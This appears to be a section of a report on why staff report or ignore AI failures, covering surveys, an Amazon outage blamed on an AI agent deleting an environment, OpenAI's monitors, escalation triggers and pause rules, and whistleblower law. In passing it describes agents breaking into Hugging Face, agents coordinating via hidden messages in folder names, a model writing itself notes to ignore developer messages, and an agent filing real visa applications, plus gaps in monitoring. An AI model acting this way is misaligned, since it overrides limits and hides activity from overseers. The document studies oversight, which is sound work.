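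The claims handler probably won't think about AI catastrophe. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, found widespread concern about cybersecurity, privacy, misinformation, lost jobs and lost skills. If she says "it's all hype", she more likely means that the tool is worse than her managers believe, and if she says "it's overwhelming", that it will take her job. The engineer with the log, by contrast, was dismissive or overwhelmed about how dangerous AI is.

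Managers may also want their staff to use AI. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career staff reported pressure to use it. A claims handler who complains about a new AI tool may look like someone who can't keep up, whereas a lab employee who finds a fault in a model may be doing what the lab hired them to do.

### Three in ten who don't feel safe reporting

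The most direct figures on reporting come from a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees surveyed had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten said they felt unsafe telling anyone in their company about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

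Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives between December 17, 2025, and January 25, 2026. According to Writer's press release, they worked in the United States and six or more European countries, at companies with at least 100 staff. HRreview places the whole sample in the UK, while Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists Australia and leaves out Ireland and the Benelux countries. Half of the employees were managers. All the employees already used generative AI at work, and Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes them as non-technical. None of the three Writer publications includes the 28% or three-in-ten figures, or the wording of the questions behind them.

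The phrase "dangerously wrong, unethical or biased" could cover anything from an invented drug dose to a sexist job advert. HRreview's headline also overstates its figures, because people who feel unsafe don't always stay silent. Many of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study feared retaliation but reported anyway.

The 28% and the three in ten also may not be the same people. Based on the published figures, the share of employees who had both seen bad output and felt unsafe reporting it could be anywhere from zero to 28%. If fear was equally common among those who had seen bad output and those who hadn't, the share would be about 8%.

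The gap between executives and employees may also be smaller than it looks. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten feel safe. Executives who knew this could all still reasonably agree that employees are comfortable raising concerns, if they took "employees" to mean most employees.

Writer has a commercial interest in these results. Dangerous output is bad publicity for AI in general, but it helps Writer sell a product that lets IT departments supervise AI. Writer's summary of the survey goes on to promote that product and claims that customers get an average return of 333%. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project includes a testimonial praising the firm's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist".

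The numbers may still be accurate, but Writer gives them dramatic labels. Its press release says 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, and its examples are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. The claims handler could fall into this group if she stopped using the tool because it had invented an exclusion.

### Unchecked output and hidden use

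The study by Gillespie and colleagues is much larger, with 32,352 employees, and less commercial. The consultancy KPMG helped to fund it, but University of Melbourne researchers conducted it independently, between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had done various things at work:

| What employees who use AI had done | At least rarely | At least sometimes |
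|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 56% | 31% |
| Seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately | 63% | 43% |

In addition, 57% had hidden their use of AI, by not revealing it or by presenting its output as their own. That figure includes people who had done so only rarely. The researchers did not ask employees whether they had told anyone about an AI tool's mistakes.

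Relying on unchecked output makes people less likely to notice a failure, and noticing is the first of the five steps. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who knew more about AI were more likely to examine its output critically (standardised coefficient 0.41), and that employees who trusted it more were less likely to (−0.24). A claims handler who thinks the tool is overrated may therefore be more likely to catch the invented exclusion, as long as she still uses it. Believing that AI is harmless probably wouldn't help in the same way.

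Hiding AI use makes it harder for an employee to feel safe reporting a failure later. If the claims handler had let her manager think she wrote the summary herself, reporting the tool's error would mean admitting that she hadn't. She might also have to admit that she pasted a customer's policy into a public chatbot. About half of the employees who used AI had put company information into a public tool.

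In the published figures, 56% of people had made mistakes because of AI and 57% had hidden their use of it, so at least 13% had done both. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 32%. But a person could have hidden AI use in one task and made a mistake in another, so these figures don't show how many mistakes employees could report only by admitting they had hidden their AI use.

A ban on AI could make this worse, because someone who uses a banned tool has to admit to breaking the ban in order to report a failure. Among employees whose organisation banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded sensitive material to AI tools or broken the rules in similar ways, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Some organisations may have introduced a ban because staff were already doing this. Other employees don't know whether reporting a failure would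 mean admitting they broke a rule, since 56% had used AI at work without knowing if they were allowed to.

Colleagues may not catch an invented exclusion either, because about half of employees who use AI at least sometimes turn to it instead of working with other people.

### Psychological safety and who uses AI

If people hide their use of AI because they fear how others will react, they should be more open about it on teams where they feel safer. In the consulting-firm survey by Reich and colleagues, which bears on this indirectly, 56% of respondents said they used AI tools in their regular work.

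Each additional point on the psychological safety scale was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI (95% interval 13% to 49%). The association is modest. If a typical employee has a 56% chance of using AI, an employee one standard deviation higher on the scale has a chance of about 60%. Among people who already used AI, psychological safety had no detectable link with how often or for how long they had used it. The association with adoption did not differ detectably by seniority, experience or region.

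Reich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who feel safe are more willing to try AI. But they surveyed people only once and relied on what they said about their own use. An employee who hides AI use from colleagues may also deny it in a workplace survey, and people who feel unsafe have the most reason to hide it. Part of the association could therefore arise because employees who feel safe are more willing to admit that they use AI.

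Either explanation makes counts of reports harder to interpret. If a safer team has 60 AI users per 100 staff instead of 56, it will encounter about 7% more failures, even if the tool is equally reliable and nobody becomes more willing to report. If the extra users had already been using AI but hiding it, the number of failures stays the same, but more people can mention them without admitting to secret use.

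### "It's all hype" and "it will replace me"

A claims handler who thinks the AI tool is overhyped won't be surprised that it invented an exclusion. She might go back to reading policies herself and tell nobody, because she assumes everyone knows the tool is unreliable. This avoids the problem in her own work, but her colleagues keep sending out incorrect letters.

Some employees avoid AI because they distrust it, but nobody has shown that they leave failures unreported. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI was not helpful, needed or used for their work, 19% preferred to work without it, and 12%, or about 3% of all employees in the study, didn't trust it. The researchers didn't establish how many had tried a tool and seen it fail, or whether any of them had told a manager.

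Writer's survey could not have found such people, because it included only employees who were using AI. Suppose 100 people try a tool, 20 see it produce something dangerous, and 10 of those 20 stop using it. A survey of the 90 remaining users would find that 11% had seen dangerous output, compared with 20% of everyone who tried the tool. A company that asks only current users for feedback will miss the people with some of the worst experiences.

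Fear of losing their jobs could also keep employees from reporting AI failures. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports Gallup surveys in which roughly 19% of US workers in early 2026 thought AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job. Those who used AI several times a week or more were over twice as likely to fear this as those who used it a few times a month or year. So the workers who see the most AI output, and presumably the most failures, are also the most worried about being replaced.

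Gallup followed the same workers over time and found that their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower when they feared for their jobs. That drop would take an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Less engaged employees may be less willing to do voluntary things such as reporting faults, but Gallup did not measure that. The better evidence that insecure workers stay quiet is still the study in which they left more of their accidents unreported, though that study was not about AI.

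In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said employees who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. A claims handler who had heard this might worry that complaining about an AI tool would sound like refusing to use it. HRreview reports that Writer warned of this.

The same fear could instead make someone eager to find fault with the tool, and the claims handler might save its worst answers to show her manager. Fortune (2026) reports that some employees in Writer's survey admitted to producing poor work to make AI look less effective. In an earlier survey by Writer and Workplace Intelligence, the reasons younger employees gave for resisting AI ranged from fear for their jobs to concern about the tools' quality.

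A few employees want AI to look bad, and some who resist it fear for their jobs. Neither survey shows that fearful employees report more genuine failures. If they do, a company could benefit, because someone searching for faults will find real ones. But a manager who suspects sabotage may ignore an accurate report. Saving the question and the answer would help, because anyone could then compare the invented exclusion with the policy, whatever the claims handler's motive for reporting it.

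### An outage at Amazon

Employees and employers can agree that something failed but disagree about whether AI was to blame. In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking system for customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter blamed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

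Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving one of Amazon's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees said that in both cases the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual work. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", though a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

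Amazon and the employees disagree mainly about how to describe what happened. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but calls this a coincidence. Loose permissions made the deletion possible, and the employees say the agent then chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but neither side has shown whether a person would have chosen to.

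It is also quite plausible that both outages involved AI by coincidence. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If half of all changes involved AI, any two outages would both involve it a quarter of the time, even if AI never made a failure more likely. The employees may also have mentioned these two outages because AI was involved. A fair test would compare how often changes made with and without AI cause outages, which would require Amazon to record which changes involved it.

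In March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting about the outages, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, or it may have kept a real pattern from the people at the meeting. The published accounts don't say who made it or why.

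Calling a failure "user error" can discourage the next report, because an engineer who reports that an agent deleted something may be officially blamed for it. It can also narrow the response, as when the sceptical engineer's ticket led only to a corrected permission. In December, though, Amazon went beyond correcting one engineer's access by writing an internal review of the outage, training staff and requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

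Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work because of the risk of error. The article doesn't say whether they had raised these doubts with a manager first.

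## Rules and channels that make reporting depend less on attitude

A company can do little about whether its staff think AI risk is hype, but it can decide how much reporting depends on their opinion. If the insurance company required claims handlers to log every summary that differed from the policy, the one who found the invented exclusion would know to report it, whatever she thought of AI. OpenAI published plans for rules like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

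### OpenAI's rules for alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI was developing escalation triggers for model behaviour, ranked by severity. The triggers were meant to cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and ways around another company's security controls. The coordination trigger would have covered the message board that staff saw in May and June.

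A trigger applies at the judging step, so it should mostly help the dismissive engineer. But OpenAI's wording leaves room for opinion. An engineer who thinks a log shows only a wrong permission may not see an "attempt" to get around anything. A trigger worded as "any call to a forbidden tool" would require less judgment.

Automated monitoring helps engineers notice failures, which has to happen before they can report them. OpenAI now requires software to check the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This should help all three engineers, because nobody can read tens of thousands of logs. It should help the overwhelmed engineer most if that engineer has been avoiding the logs.

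The monitors are meant to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If those teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's account, published eight days later, limits the pause rule to the most severe alerts.

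On June 27, the on-call staff could let the test continue without showing that it was safe. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. A responder with no strong opinion would therefore pause the test. But a dismissive responder could still close the alert as false within five minutes, reasoning that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks.

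The two half-hours add up to an hour, and an agent can take many actions in that time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, which works out to about 290 an hour.

At least one real response took longer. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a case where the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. The alert may not have been severe enough to trigger the pause rule, but the case shows that fast detection doesn't guarantee a fast stop. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

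OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond to an incident, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This helps at the third step, when people decide whether a failure is their job, and it should help staff whatever their attitude toward AI risk. However, because the plan assigns responsibility to teams, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. Naming the person on duty would make that harder to assume.

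The rule on restarts may prove the most useful of these. If someone had been required to sign off before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, that person would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

### Letting any employee flag a case

On September 16 OpenAI added a process for publishing cases of misaligned behaviour. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, take longer.

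An engineer who flags a simple case can check within about two weeks whether OpenAI published it. This visible follow-up should help the overwhelmed engineer expect a report to have some effect. Follow-up is weakest for the most serious cases because they are the most likely to involve other companies or to raise legal and security reasons for delay. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice in the meantime.

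The published cases could also help dismissive staff, who may never have seen an example of what to look for. In one of the first six cases, a model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. An engineer who has read about this is more likely to recognise a strange note in a log. Concrete stories of harm had a similar effect in Nahar and colleagues' study, although those stories involved the practitioners' own systems.

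The process allows employees to flag a case but doesn't require them to, so it doesn't replace a trigger. Employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had already done that without a special process, but they were unsuccessful.

### What happens to a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published its general rules for reporting, the Raising Concerns Policy, on January 12, before the agents built their message board. The policy defines an AI safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Misleading output that could cause harm is one example. Someone who doesn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe could easily report a failure under that definition.

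The policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of AI safety rules.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or an anonymous line, among others | Ordinary work discussions, or Compliance or the anonymous line if those don't suffice |
| Acknowledgement | Usually within two business days | No stated time |
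| What the company examines | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Update to the person who reported | Within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | When the review ends, with no stated deadline |
| Later check for retaliation | After 30–45 days, for some kinds of case | None stated |

Most model failures belong in the right-hand column, where the promises are weaker. An overwhelmed engineer who doubts that a report will help can't even count on an answer by a certain date. The promises differ because a question about model behaviour may have no clear answer after 30 days, but OpenAI could still promise a progress update by then.

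The review might not have helped the two employees either, because executives who had read the warnings and still put the schedule first could say that the right people had decided with enough information. But Compliance can forward a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which might have judged the decision itself.

To protect staff who fear the consequences of reporting, OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative to expect retaliation similar to this. OpenAI's anonymous reporting line, introduced in April 2024, lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report.

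When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements prohibit except in legally protected disclosures. The policy also lists mishandling restricted data and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee could therefore raise a genuine safety concern and commit misconduct in the same conversation. After the October dismissals, staff have good reason to want that boundary explained with examples.

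AIWI warns staff that reporting internally may increase their risk. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. Judging which route is riskier also requires knowing how many people use each. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally but made up 90% of retaliation cases, those who reported externally would have been about twice as likely to suffer retaliation.

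None of this does much to get dismissive staff to report failures. OpenAI asks employees to speak up when they have a concern, but a person who sees only an ordinary bug has no concern to raise.

### What companies commit to in public

Companies also publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks from AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

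The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture and who makes decisions, was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting their competitors' practices. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. An overwhelmed employee who reads that has little reason to think a report would lead to a pause.

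The scores predate OpenAI's 2026 changes, and they measure written commitments, so a company with a vague document could still handle reports well. But a vague framework gives staff fewer specific commitments to cite when they report a problem. If a company has promised to pause training under stated conditions, an employee can point out that those conditions have been met, regardless of how serious they think the danger is.

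### How much danger the law requires

Legal protection helps at the last step, when staff decide whether reporting is safe. California's SB 53 law protects safety disclosures only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The table compares SB 53 with other rules.

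| Rule | What the report must concern | Could someone who thinks AI catastrophe is hype use it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | A safety concern that needs more attention | Yes |
| SB 53, for safety disclosures | A catastrophic danger | Rarely |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Sometimes |
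| EU whistleblower law | A possible breach of EU law | Yes, if the failure may have broken a law |

A sceptic could meet the California threshold in some cases. Someone who dismisses the idea of AI taking over might still believe that an agent with access to a bank's payment systems could cause $1 billion in damage, because the concern there is software with too many permissions. But someone who thinks such losses are also hype could hardly claim to be warning about a danger they believe is real.

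The threshold is also too high to cover most of the failures seen by concerned staff. The engineer's log showed no changes to customer data, and many further events would have to follow before 50 people were injured. Even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's separate threshold for companies to report incidents, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. So the protection Charlie Bullock of LawAI described for internal reports may not cover a report about one strange log.

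An employee who is sceptical of AI risk may find it easier to report breaches of the law. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can report failures to comply with the law to California's attorney general. Employees can notice that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, whatever they think about catastrophic risk. However, it is unclear what counts as a violation, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

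The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protecting a report. The danger reported would still have to be substantial and specific, which the concerned engineer could most easily show. An overwhelmed engineer may be convinced that AI will end in disaster, but that fear is too general. A sceptic's complaint about a named agent and a named tool is specific, but may not be substantial.

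Congress had not passed the bill by August 20, 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That version would also cover contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act had its own whistleblower protections. Without a federal law, private-sector staff depend on state laws, most of which protect only people who report illegal conduct.

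In the EU, protection depends on a possible breach of law, not on the size of the danger. This leaves a gap, because a model can behave alarmingly without anyone having broken EU law. The protection covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, according to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy. Going to the press is protected only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

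Even a good law mostly helps employees after the harm is done, and only if they can show why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. For colleagues who watch such a dispute, the possibility of eventual legal help is little reassurance when they are deciding whether to report a problem.

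### How incidents come to light

According to GovAI, an AI policy research group, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies themselves, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. A company's announcement may have begun with an employee's report, but outsiders rarely find out whether it did. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, developers identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Either nobody had noticed those incidents earlier, or staff had noticed them and reporting or escalation failed.

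Some failures take months to find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes its first six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one.

Monitors may already find more failures than staff do. In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged everything employees reported separately, and more, according to IT Brief UK. This is the most direct evidence that any of these measures works, but staff report the failures that are easiest to see, and those are probably also the easiest for software to detect. If the monitor had caught all of 30 reported failures, for example, that would suggest that it misses fewer than 10% of all failures only if those 30 were a random sample.

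The US government has started asking companies to report AI incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and began designing a process for disclosure. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

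A duty to disclose failures to the government could make managers more receptive to hearing about them, because managers can only report failures they know about. But it may also make them prefer not to know. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would reward companies for reporting early and candidly. It also recommends that the rules cover near misses and failures during training, evaluation and internal use. The engineer's log records a near miss, so under current rules a company could fix the permission without telling anyone outside.

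METR proposes that companies log all serious incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The researchers would run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against users' intentions, The Decoder reports. If each log entry recorded who noticed the failure and when, the company could count the failures that its monitors found and its staff missed.

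An outside investigation gives an overwhelmed employee reason to think that a report might matter even if managers ignore it. But according to The Decoder, METR's questions are mostly about the model: which conditions produced the behaviour, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether training rewarded it. Investigators could answer all of them without learning why the late-May team's observation went no further. To find that out, they would have to use the staff interviews to ask who saw what and whom they told.

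METR's review of the Hugging Face attack couldn't do this. It focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and left out the earlier incidents from training, according to METR's text as republished by beSpacific (2026). The late-May sighting and the June 27 advice therefore fell outside its main period. Later reviews may go further, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supports a requirement for independent verification in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

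### Failures that no rule describes

Written triggers can cover only the failures their writers thought of. A list from early 2026 might have included forbidden tools and stolen passwords but not messages hidden in folder names. Most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Companies can reduce the problem by basing reporting triggers on results instead of methods. The trigger "an agent reached something we had closed off" would have covered the internet access in both May and July, though the agents used different flaws. A company could also tell staff to report anything they can't explain, but reporting would then depend on the engineer's opinion again, because dismissive staff will usually have an explanation.

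Reading a random sample of the logs that nobody flagged would be a better check. If people read 300 of them carefully and found no failures, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the unflagged logs contained a failure those readers would recognise.

### Too many reports

More reports can also make the serious ones harder to spot. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Staff who repeatedly open alerts and find nothing may start to skim them.

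Suppose agents complete a million runs, of which 100 contain a serious failure. A trigger catches 95 of those but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff then receive about 10,100 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred of them serious. A second check that keeps 90% of the serious alerts and 2% of the others would leave about 285 alerts, 30% of them serious. Staff could manage that number, but the second check would discard nine or ten serious failures.

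Ranking alerts by severity, as OpenAI does, is a check of this kind. It gives great influence to whoever writes the ranking. If that person regards messages between agents as harmless, the next message board will rank low, and nobody will be paged about it at night.

### Leaving it to the monitor

Staff may also stop reporting because they assume the software has already reported the failure. Nobody appears to have measured this at an AI company, but it would resemble the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency are less likely to help when others are present.

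In the invented figures, the concerned engineer has a 32% chance of reporting a log. If a monitor independently catches 80% of failures, the chance that the engineer or the monitor flags the failure is 86%. If the engineer then relies on the monitor, and the chance of seeing the failure as their own job falls from 0.7 to 0.2, their chance of reporting drops to 9%, but the combined chance is still 82%.

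The monitor is therefore well worth having. The loss is mostly in the failures it can't detect, where the chance of a report falls from 32% to 9%. A company could limit this loss by telling staff which systems the monitor doesn't cover and which failures it has missed, so they know when a report depends on them.

### Anonymity in a small team

Even if a report is anonymous, its contents may reveal who sent it. If only four people could have read a log, a manager who hears about the report has only four people to suspect, and knowing their attitudes toward AI risk can narrow the suspicion further. Suppose that three of the four are dismissive and one is known to be concerned, and that each reports at the rate in the original example. If exactly one report arrives, there is a 67% chance that it came from the concerned engineer.

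A written trigger would help here too. If it raised the three dismissive engineers' chance of reporting to 32%, the manager's best guess about who reported would be right only 25% of the time. The trigger was meant to change what dismissive staff do, but it also gives their concerned colleague some protection, because filing a required report is little evidence of what a person believes. An automated alert for the same event would protect that colleague more, because it could occur without anyone on the team reporting anything.
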